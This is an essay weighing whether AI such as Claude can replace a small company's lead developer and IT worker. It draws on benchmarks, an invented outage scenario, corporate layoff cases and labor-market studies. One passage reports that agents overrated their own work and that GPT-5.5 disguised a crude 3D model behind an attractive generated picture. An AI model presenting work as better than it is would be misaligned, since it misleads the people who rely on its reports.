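The evidence that Claude can handle outages is fairly good. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5%, 20 points above the previous best model, on a test that covers connecting systems and "observability", which means diagnosing faults from a running system's records. The model still failed to solve about one problem in three on its first attempt, and some outages need a person on site, for example to press a server's power button.

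Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. But he excludes most jobs from that comparison because they involve more than using a computer. A lead developer's job fits his description of computer work better than most jobs do, and better than the IT worker's, which also includes dealing with damaged equipment.

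### Months of upkeep

None of these tests covers months of work by an agent on one company's systems. This is a serious omission, because maintaining systems is a large part of both jobs.

Upkeep is mostly short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that reckoning a year of maintenance is well within Claude's reach. The difficulty is that small error rates add up. Suppose an agent installs an update every week and each one goes smoothly with probability 0.98. If the failures are independent, then:

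P(no failure in a year) = 0.98^52 ≈ 0.35

The company should therefore expect at least one bad update in most years. The agent would need to succeed 99.5% of the time to have a 77% chance of a year without one. The IT worker would have had some bad updates too, but would have known what the last one looked like and would probably have recognised the next one sooner.

It is less clear that an agent would learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Running a server is different from playing a board game, and an agent can keep notes in a file and read them before each session, which covers much of what a person would remember. But this works only if the agent writes down the right details, and people often learn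 which detail mattered when it causes trouble a second time.

### Whether a subscription can replace anyone

Some people would say that a subscription can't replace staff, since someone has to direct Claude. On this view, the company has given the two jobs to someone else. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* offers some support for this. It found that AI used at work was usually not self-sufficient, and concluded that companies were dividing tasks between people and AI more than automating whole jobs.

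However, directing Claude may take very little time. In the same survey, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most, revised another 27% more extensively, and reworked or redid 5%. If the owner can direct Claude in four hours a week, the company has eliminated 1.9 of the two jobs, and it is reasonable to say that it replaced its staff.

So the disagreement is about how many hours it takes to direct Claude and, more importantly, whether the person directing it needs to know the field. Most of the workers in the survey were presumably checking work they understood. An owner who can't read code might edit even less than they did, because the owner wouldn't see what needed editing. The client in goatwrangler's account also directed Claude, and their websites went up and down for over a week.

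An owner without technical expertise can tell whether the order form accepts an order, but not whether a stranger could read the customer database. Some hidden problems can be tested in ways the owner can judge. For example, the owner can ask Claude to restore last night's backup onto a spare machine, then look for yesterday's orders there. Someone has to know to ask for this test, although Claude would probably suggest it if the owner asked what a careful IT worker would check.

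Using a second agent to check the first has limited benefit. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their own work and that adding a critic agent improved the results. But when it built an AI judge to replace human judges, the AI passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3% for the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model to catch this, so an owner who saw only the picture would miss it.

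The case for replacement is much stronger if another technical employee stayed on. Someone who already knew the systems could direct Claude in far less time than an owner could, and would recognise a bad answer.

### A failed server update on a Friday night

An invented example shows how the two workers' knowledge might have been useful. Suppose the company's order system and invoicing program run on the same server. At nine in the evening on a Friday, the last day of the month, the server installs a security update that replaces a piece of shared software, and the order system stops.

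With the long-serving staff, the IT worker gets an alert on their phone and calls the lead developer, who remembers that the payment part of the order system needs the old version of the shared software, because the same thing happened two years ago. Normally they would put the old version back and restart the server, but both know that the invoicing program is in the middle of its monthly run and that restarting the server would send some customers two invoices. They put the old version back, restart only the order system, and leave the rest until the morning. Customers can order again at twenty to ten.

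Without the IT worker, the first risk is that nobody notices a fault. If the alert still goes to the dismissed worker's phone, the owner hears about the fault from an annoyed customer. A company can prevent this by sending alerts to someone else or having an agent watch the server, but it has to know that the alert exists.

Suppose the owner does get the message and opens Claude Code at half past nine. If Claude has access to the server, it will probably find the fault quickly. The server's records show what the update changed and the error that followed, and agents are good at connecting the two. Osmani reports in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* that the model found a fault in video-calling software that two other leading models had missed. Much as in this example, the cause was an unnoticed change in behaviour. Claude might even have the order system running before the lead developer would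 have started work on it.

The outcome then depends on how the agent handles the restart. A careful agent would check what else was running on the server, see the invoicing program and ask before interrupting it. It might also find two sets of invoices from an earlier month, sent a few minutes apart, and work out what had happened. But if it doesn't check, or if it asks the owner "Is it safe to restart?" and the owner says yes because they want to go to bed, some customers will get two invoices.

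Claude can recover a lot of what the staff knew by inspecting the code, the settings and the records of past faults. It can find out that the order system uses an old version of the shared software, but it will have more trouble finding out why if the lead developer made that choice on the phone with the payment supplier. Some facts leave no trace on the server, such as the name of the supplier's engineer who answers the phone on a Friday night, or which customer will leave if their order is late again.

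Almost all of this could have been written down. A page headed "Do not restart on the last day of the month" would have prevented the duplicate invoices, and Claude reads documentation more reliably than most people do. But people often don't write down what they have always done, because they don't realize they know it.

Before the two workers left, the company could have had Claude read the systems, draft the documentation and question them about the gaps. That might have taken a few hours a day during their notice period. A better way to find the gaps would be to break a copy of the server and have the owner repair it with Claude while the workers watched without speaking. Afterwards, they would add to the documentation whatever they had most wanted to point out. All this depends on the goodwill of two people who have just lost their jobs, and on an employer that lets them work through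 their notice.

Documentation also goes out of date. If Claude changes the server every week, it has to record those changes, and somebody has to notice if it stops doing so. Even good notes don't help when Claude is unavailable, as Fable 5 was when Anthropic suspended access to it in 2026.

### Employers that replaced staff with AI

Public accounts of what happened after a company replaced staff with AI mostly concern customer service. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024, updated July 2026) lists Uber as having cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service department as part of an effort to "embrace artificial intelligence". An announcement like this shows what a company hoped for, but results take longer to appear, and few companies have a reason to publish bad ones.

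In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, which it estimated was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human.

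Klarna dropped the idea that it needed hardly any people alongside its AI assistant, but it kept the assistant. In late 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 customer service agents. The best-known reversal is therefore also a documented case of AI taking over work and keeping it for well over a year, although many people wrongly describe it as a company trying AI and giving up.

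Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much more fully. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, but the workers' union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer the phone themselves. In August the bank apologised, acknowledged that it still needed the jobs, and let the workers stay. The bot could probably answer many of the calls, but the bank misjudged how many would be left for staff.

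These cases are older than the current Claude models, and a company that tried the same thing in late 2026 would probably get further. They are also poor evidence for either side of the Reddit claim, because customer service consists of many short, similar conversations, so a company can give AI the easy ones and keep people for the rest. A department of two has much less room to divide its work this way. If Claude can do 80% of the work of 700 agents, the company still has 140 people who know how to do the rest, whereas a company that dismisses both of its IT staff has nobody to do the remaining 20% of their work.

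Commonwealth Bank discovered its problem within weeks, because callers had to wait and managers had to answer calls, whereas a company whose backups have stopped working may not find out for a year. The bank could also keep its 45 workers, since they hadn't all left. A small company that changed its mind would have to rehire its two former employees, who might have other jobs by then, or pay them by the hour as contractors to explain the server.

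## When a layoff counts as caused by AI

AI caused the two layoffs if the company would have kept both positions without AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relied on much the same counterfactual test in February 2026. He said that some companies blame AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", but that some of the displacement is real (Fortune, 2026).

In this test, "without AI" has to mean that nobody at the company thought any AI product could do this work. Removing only the Anthropic subscription isn't enough, since a company that couldn't buy Claude would probably have bought something similar from OpenAI. The test also needs a date. If the company would have let both people go in the spring anyway, AI brought the layoffs forward by about six months. That matters a lot to someone with rent to pay, but the post makes a stronger claim.

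More than one cause can pass the test. Suppose the company lost a large customer in the summer. The owner wouldn't have risked dismissing the people who understood the order system if the company had kept that customer, and would have found the savings somewhere else if Claude hadn't existed. Both the lost customer and Claude then caused the layoff, and it is pointless to ask which was the real reason.

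AI may also have caused one worker's layoff but not the other's. A company that needed to save one salary might have dismissed both workers because Claude seemed able to cover the remaining work. It would have dismissed one of them even without Claude, whether or not it gave both the same explanation.

### Five situations that people call replacement

The most literal kind of replacement is substitution, where Claude does the two workers' tasks. The owner spends a few hours a week directing it, the order form still works, and the company no longer needs the positions.

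AI can also cause a layoff by making the remaining staff faster, so that fewer people produce the same output. This requires that other technical staff stayed on, and nobody could say which of the lead developer's tasks Claude had taken over. It also requires that the company has no further work worth doing. Aaron Levie, quoted in *AI Layoffs* (2026), a blog's collection of press reports and comments, argues that companies are taking on software projects they couldn't previously afford. In that case, a company with a faster team has a reason to keep everyone. This is plausible for a software company, but less so for one that mainly needs its order form to keep working.

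Sometimes a company lays off staff because it expects AI to take over their work soon, though it hasn't yet. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton business school, says many employers who blame AI only expect it to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he says in *Six Data Points That Prove AI Is Not Behind the 2025 Layoff*, an article by the software vendor SoftwareSeni. Such a layoff still passes the counterfactual test, because the company would have kept its staff if it had expected less of AI, but the cause is a belief about AI that may be wrong.

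A company can also lay people off to fund its spending on AI, even if no AI takes over their work. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Meta was planning large layoffs, partly to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. This is very unlikely to explain the October layoffs, because a subscription costs far less than two salaries. The explanation would work only if the company had an extraordinary usage bill or was building its own AI product.

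The remaining possibility is AI washing, where the company would have dismissed the two workers anyway. The research firm Forrester applies the term to companies that attribute "financially motivated cuts" to AI, according to LeadDev, a site for software managers. That wording is a little too broad, since a company that really does replace two people with Claude usually does so to save money too. A company can also engage in AI washing without lying, because an owner who has to save two salaries and has just watched Claude build a web page may sincerely believe that Claude was the reason.

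### Evidence that would tell them apart

| Situation | Positions kept without AI? | Who does the work afterwards | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Yes | Claude, with someone directing it | Claude use jumps after the layoffs, with few contractor invoices |
| Fewer people for the same output | Yes | Remaining technical staff, using Claude | The team was already getting through its work faster |
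| A bet on AI | Yes | Perhaps nobody yet | Little testing of Claude on this work beforehand |
| Cutting pay to fund AI | Yes | Other staff, or nobody | AI spending close to the pay saved |
| AI washing | No | Contractors, other staff or nobody | Falling sales, and cuts to jobs that Claude can't do |

The most useful evidence is who does the work a few months after the layoff. The Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul and said it would also outsource some corporate functions overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that a union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". If people abroad now do the same tasks, AI hasn't replaced the workers in those jobs, although it may have replaced workers in others.

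The October company could have done something similar on a small scale by hiring an outside IT support firm. Bringing in a contractor for two hours when Claude can't solve a problem would be consistent with Claude having replaced the IT worker, but paying a contractor every month to do the worker's old job would not. In the second case, the poster might be wrong about their own position but right about the lead developer's.

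Rehiring is harder to interpret. TechSpot reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. If the October company asked the lead developer to come back after the order system failed, that would suggest it had wrongly expected AI to do the work. If it did so after winning a new customer, it had probably made the layoffs because it was short of money. If it rehired no one, that would show very little, because companies rarely take people back after any kind of layoff. Visier, a workplace data company, found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to their former employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025).

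The company's finances also help, but they don't settle the question. The internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its workforce in May 2026 while its revenue was growing by 34% a year, so falling sales can't have been the reason. But healthy companies also cut staff to raise profits, and struggling ones sometimes find that AI can do the work. At a small company, the poster may have known whether it was paying its suppliers late. Other dismissals that week would also be relevant. If the company dismissed a warehouse worker too, Claude is a less convincing explanation for all three dismissals.

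### Patreon, Atlassian, Block and Snap

In July 2026 Patreon, a website where people pay creators for their work, laid off 93 people, about 20% of its staff. The Next Web's *Patreon cut 20% of its staff* quotes a message from Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, who wrote, "We are not making the above changes because we believe AI replaces humans." He also wrote that AI had "fundamentally transformed" the tech industry and changed how Patreon worked and organised itself.

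The two statements are compatible. Conte denied that AI was replacing staff, but he did not deny that a smaller staff with AI tools could produce the same output, and his remarks about how the company organises itself suggest he may believe it. His main explanation was that the market had changed profoundly in six months and Patreon needed lower costs. The cuts would pass the counterfactual test if Patreon would have kept the 93 people in the same market without AI, but nothing Conte wrote settles whether it would have.

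The Next Web finds the layoffs jarring because Patreon's podcasters generated $629 million in 2025, a third more than the year before, but that figure measures the podcasters' success rather than Patreon's profit. The severance terms are slightly better evidence about Patreon's finances. Everyone laid off received at least 16 weeks' pay, which a company about to run out of cash would have struggled to offer.

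Atlassian, which makes project management software, cut about 1,600 jobs in March, or 10% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote that the cuts were to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen the company's finances. He said Atlassian's philosophy was not to replace people with AI, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't affect how many roles the company needed in some areas.

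AI may therefore have contributed to these layoffs in three ways, by creating something to spend the money on, by reducing the need for some jobs, and by lowering Atlassian's share price. The price had plunged beforehand because investors feared that developments in AI would disrupt the business of selling software. AI can cause layoffs in the third way even at a company that doesn't use it.

LeadDev reports that observers have called Atlassian's layoffs a likely case of AI washing. That seems a bit unfair. Cannon-Brookes openly gave a financial reason, and without AI the company's share price might not have fallen and it might have had no new investment to fund. The cuts could well pass the counterfactual test even if Claude or a similar product does none of the work the 1,600 people did.

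Block, a payments company, announced in February that it would lay off about 4,000 people. Tech Jack Solutions puts this at roughly 40% of the workforce and says that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, partly credited AI tools with making smaller, flatter teams possible. On this account, Block needed fewer people for the same output. But it must also have been betting that it could run with 40% fewer people, since it is hard to see how any company could have tested that in advance.

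The investor Marc Andreessen instead attributes layoffs like these to overstaffing. He claims that nearly every big company has had two to four times as many staff as it needs for decades, and that AI is the "catalyst/excuse" for fixing this. But the two give opposite results on the counterfactual test. AI caused Block's layoffs if the company had too many staff and would otherwise have kept them for another ten years, but it was only an excuse if Block was about to cut them anyway.

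Coverage of layoffs at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, shows how easily the stated reason changes as others repeat it. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news brief, includes Snap among technology companies that announced large layoffs because of AI. The Next Web also lists Snap's cuts, but it reports that the companies on its list said AI had changed how the work got done, and almost none said it had taken the jobs. Snap's inclusion in either list is consistent with all five situations.

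### Reasons to overstate AI's role, and to understate it

Companies may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs because it sounds better than weak sales or past over-hiring. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm quoted by SoftwareSeni, wrote that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors". In a survey of employers by Resume.org, a careers site, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was viewed more favourably than financial constraints. This is the most direct evidence of AI washing. But employers can emphasise a cause that is real, and those surveyed cited AI, restructuring and tight budgets about equally often as reasons for layoffs.

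In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes a larger study he led. He and his colleagues analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employee reviews. The average share price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, so if companies blame AI to please investors, it mostly doesn't work. But Block's shares jumped, and executives may pay more attention to one famous success than to an average.

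The study also found that companies made AI layoffs more often as they invested in AI more often, and that some cut staff first to free up money for the investment. This suggests that many of the layoffs were really connected to AI, although a company might announce both the investments and the layoffs just to look modern.

The best reply to the charge of AI washing is that it lumps together companies that lied and companies that were too optimistic. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60% of whom had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. The cuts made in anticipation still pass the counterfactual test, because the companies would not have made them without expecting those efficiencies. The 2% figure also leaves out small cuts, such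 as the loss of two jobs, and the survey predates the models on sale in October. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) on the Atlassian and Block layoffs takes a similar middle position, calling the automation story "partly true".

Employers also have reasons to play down AI. Patreon depends on creators, many of whom dislike AI, and a week before the layoffs it had begun blocking AI companies from collecting their work. Telling the remaining staff that software replaced their colleagues could also hurt morale, since it gives them reason to wonder who is next. Ma and his colleagues found that employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general, and that companies where workers felt worse about AI tended to be less productive. Citing AI as the reason in writing may also carry legal risks.

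New York State's form for advance notice of large layoffs has a box for employers to tick if AI was involved. SoftwareSeni reports that none of the 162 companies that had filed since March 2025 ticked it, and takes this to mean that companies exaggerate AI's role in public. But the companies may equally have told the truth in public and been cautious on an official form, and most of them may never have mentioned AI anywhere. Employers may give different reasons to different audiences, so it matters who heard the reason in the October case.

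### What a manager tells two workers

Someone who dismisses two people in a meeting room isn't speaking to investors, so if the company is small and privately owned, the main motive for exaggerating AI's role largely disappears, unless the owner is trying to sell the business or borrow money. The two workers would also have been hard to fool, because they knew the company's systems and may have set up Claude themselves. They were in a far better position to judge whether it could do their jobs than a Block shareholder was to judge Dorsey's claim.

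There are still private reasons to blame AI. "Claude can do this now" is easier to say than "we can't afford you", which might get back to customers and suppliers. It is also much easier than telling someone after many years that their work isn't good enough. But telling two long-serving employees that a cheap subscription can do their jobs is insulting, and the company may need their passwords and their help with the handover, so a cautious manager would talk vaguely about restructuring instead.

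If a manager did tell the two workers that AI was the reason for the layoffs, this is probably better evidence than a press release making the same claim. It would still show only what the manager believed, and the manager could be wrong that AI can do their jobs. If the poster inferred the reason from the timing, the inference is only as reliable as the poster's knowledge of the company's finances and plans.

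### The Challenger count

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employers gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the figures are not an independent measure of what caused each cut.

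In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) reports 75,321 announced job cuts for November 2026 and 692,510 for the year so far. According to CFi.CN, employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, to AI. From January to November, the AI figure was 142,393, about 21% of all cuts. That was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, while total cuts fell by 41%.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a record 38,579 in May and only 1,265 in October, the month of the Reddit post. May and November together account for about 42% of the year's AI cuts, so the count depends heavily on when a few large employers announce cuts. The 97% drop from May to October does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace people.

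Whether a layoff counts as caused by AI also depends on plans that may never happen. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Some of those workers will still be there in three years, and others would have retired by then anyway. The size of the cut within that range will depend on technology that nobody has tested yet.

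The count could be too high or too low. Let N be the number of cuts that employers attribute to AI, s the share of those that pass the counterfactual test, and M the number of AI-caused layoffs that employers never announce or put down to something else. Then:

layoffs caused by AI = s × N + M

If s is one half, about 71,000 of this year's 142,393 cuts pass the test. The count is then too high if M is below 71,000 and too low if M is above that. Nobody knows s or M well. AI washing and plans that companies abandon both lower s. M includes AI-caused layoffs that employers preferred to call "restructuring" and those at companies too small for anyone to notice.

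AI can also reduce employment without any layoffs. Lichtenberg notes that a count of announcements leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. He was describing a similar count by the bank Goldman Sachs, which reached 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 15,000 more than Challenger's total at the same point, so even counting stated reasons involves judgement about what employers meant.

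The two jobs in the Reddit post are almost certainly missing from both counts, because a small company that dismisses two people has no reason to announce it. Even if thousands of small companies did the same in October, the month would still have been recorded as the year's quietest for AI layoffs.

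## What employment data show about developers and IT staff

Payroll records show who has a job whatever the employer says, unlike counts of announced layoffs. If companies were widely replacing experienced technical staff with AI, their employment should be falling relative to employment in jobs that AI can't do. There was little sign of that up to mid-2026. Companies were instead hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, which is different from dismissing a long-serving lead developer.

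### How researchers look for an effect

A graph of developer jobs over time is weak evidence of AI's effect on them. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back as interest rates rose. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this period, in November 2022. The graph would look the same whether developers lost their jobs in 2023 because of interest rates, earlier over-hiring or AI.

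Researchers therefore compare occupations. They list the tasks in each occupation, estimate how many a language model could do or speed up, and rank the occupations by exposure. Software developers rank near the top and home health aides near the bottom. If employment grows more slowly in the more exposed occupations, AI is a plausible cause, although anything else that hurts office jobs more than manual ones would produce the same pattern.

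Comparing age groups within the exposed occupations helps test whether expensive borrowing explains the fall in employment. Expensive borrowing gives a company a reason to spend less on developers of every age, so a fall among young developers alone suggests a different cause. But it isn't conclusive, because companies that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which most hurts people looking for a first job.

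### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs other companies' payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is:

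0.89 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ −0.19

Exposed occupations employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if employment there had kept pace with other occupations. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%.

A second comparison is between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

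| Age | Employment change relative to the least exposed occupations | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18% | −25% to −11% |
| 26–30 | −5% | −11% to +2% |
| 31–34 | −1% | −7% to +4% |
| 35–40 | 0% | −6% to +6% |
| 41–49 | +3% | −3% to +9% |
| 50 and over | −1% | −7% to +5% |

There is a clear fall for the youngest group and no clear change for anyone over 30. But the ranges for older workers are wide enough to include a 7% fall in employment for people over 50 in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed. The study is good evidence against a collapse in jobs for long-serving staff, but it can't rule out that some thousands of them have lost their jobs to AI.

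Interest rates don't seem to explain the gap among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the fall changes from 17.9% to 17.8%. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring in the technology industry can't fully explain it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had accepted in February that rates affect overall employment, but they considered them a poor explanation for a drop concentrated in entry-level hiring.

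Education is a bigger problem for the study. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this roughly halves the fall, to 9.1%. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together reduces it to 8.0%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The market for young graduates may be weak for some reason other than AI. Or AI may affect graduates most because it is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

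Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all the fall. Still, a bad job market for young people in general doesn't easily explain the pattern. A tracker from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) shows that among home health aides, whose work AI can do little of, the youngest workers have gained more jobs than older ones.

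The gap in the study comes from hiring. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen, and it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if companies were replacing existing staff with AI, as the Reddit post claims one company did.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand Claude whole tasks, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. In the second group, employment of workers over 40 has tended to grow slightly faster. One explanation is that AI replaces knowledge that people have written down and adds to the value of knowledge they pick up on the job. Two long-serving technical workers should have plenty of that on-the-job knowledge.

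### Studies that found less

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how fast the mix of occupations across the US economy is changing. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI was widespread. It found no visible connection between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. In an article for Brookings, the researchers described the labor market as broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

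The June 2026 update had similar results. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports a modest effect on employment and no change in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. Kelly (2026), in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*, reports that the researchers found AI's impact similar to the early internet's.

This seems to contradict the Stanford study, but mostly it doesn't. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among them therefore comes to at most:

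0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011

That is about 1% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in a measure of the whole economy. The Stanford researchers don't see widespread job losses either. In their sample, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Anthropic's economists found something similar. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) rank occupations by combining what language models could do with what people use them for. Computer programmers come first, with 75% of their work covered, according to TechInformed. Unemployment had not clearly risen in the most exposed occupations. However, City AM's *Anthropic* reports that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in these occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result only marginally significant. In July, Fortune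 (2026) quoted McCrory as still seeing no significant impact on the US labour market. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

Goldman Sachs comes closest to finding jobs that AI has already removed. In its December analysis, reported by Lichtenberg, the bank found that the parts of the economy with more AI adoption had higher unemployment and weaker job growth outside manufacturing. Employment was weakest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. This could partly reflect industries turning to AI because they were already in trouble. Goldman used a model to estimate the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

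The 11,000 figure includes people companies never hired. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* gives the official count for March 2026 as 1.9 million layoffs and discharges and 5.5 million hires. Even if all 11,000 were layoffs, AI would account for about 0.6% of monthly layoffs and discharges.

Goldman has become somewhat more pessimistic during the year. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August its analysts described AI's effects on employment as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo described them as spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. An office that dismisses its IT staff could belong to any of these industries, so the dismissals might not appear in statistics on technology companies.

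### Developers and IT workers in official figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the two jobs in the post separately. In 2024 it counted about 1.7 million software developers, nearly 900,000 computer support specialists and about 330,000 network and systems administrators. It expected jobs for developers and software testers to grow by about 15% over the following decade, while support jobs shrank by about 3% and administration jobs by about 4%. The Bureau made these projections too early to take much account of agents like Claude Code. But they suggest that the poster's job was already less secure than a developer's, partly because cloud providers had been taking over server management for years.

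Unemployment is harder to measure for a single occupation than for the whole workforce. The US rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and only about one American worker in 500 is a network or systems administrator. The sample therefore includes perhaps a hundred of them, and two more people out of work would raise their unemployment rate from 3% to 5%. The figures for developers are steadier because there are about five times as many of them, but a monthly change of a percentage point is still weak evidence of a real shift.

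The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job. A developer who takes a job driving a delivery van no longer counts as an unemployed developer, and one who stops looking for work is left out of the unemployment rate. Using broader groups, Goldman found that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. Both jobs in the post are technology jobs, but the two workers' long tenures suggest that they weren't among the youngest in the field.

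### Hiring at Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic, a company that uses Claude for nearly everything. From early 2025 to mid-2026, juniors there fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Guardian reported the initial share of hires as nearly 30%.

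Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that the widely repeated figure of 22% is the share of interactive Claude sessions that Anthropic employees devote to managing Claude agents, up from 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's article, misleadingly reports it as a share of employees' time. The calculation excludes time they spend in meetings or away from Claude. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) reports that the share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. Infrastructure is also the closest match to the IT worker's job.

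The falling shares don't mean that Anthropic employs fewer juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as reporting that the company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff went from 61% of the workforce to 56%. If all these changes cover roughly the same period, the number of junior technical staff grew by a factor of:

3 × (0.56 × 0.14) / (0.61 × 0.21) ≈ 1.8

By the same calculation, the number of more senior technical staff roughly tripled. Anthropic therefore probably has far more junior technical employees than it did, although it might have hired still more without AI. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

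Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny. The newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. A company about to sell shares has an interest in showing that its product lets a firm do more with fewer people. The study also includes speculation about one-person start-ups that use swarms of agents to earn billions of dollars, which reads like a pitch to investors.

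Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that more code isn't necessarily better code and that the employees who adopted new tools weren't a random group. Hiring fewer young people is also awkward publicity. A larger problem is that Anthropic owns all the data, so outsiders can't check them. Hochstein, an engineer who writes about complex systems, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

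Hochstein thinks the hiring figures show that agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks but can't yet match senior engineers' judgement or independence. Managers at Anthropic now care less about technical specialism and more about judgement and autonomy. If the Reddit poster's company has the same priorities, and could keep only one person, it should have kept the lead developer.

Anthropic also treated its existing staff differently. When a team that wrote short texts for the company's website began using AI for them, its members moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. The study describes internal moves as a priority and reports that employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Such moves are much easier at a company that is tripling in size than at a business with two technical employees, which has no obvious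 place to move them.

### Gallup's finding about workers who use AI

In June 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a predicted layoff probability of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. The survey covered more than 23,000 US workers, 660 of whom were unemployed after a layoff, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

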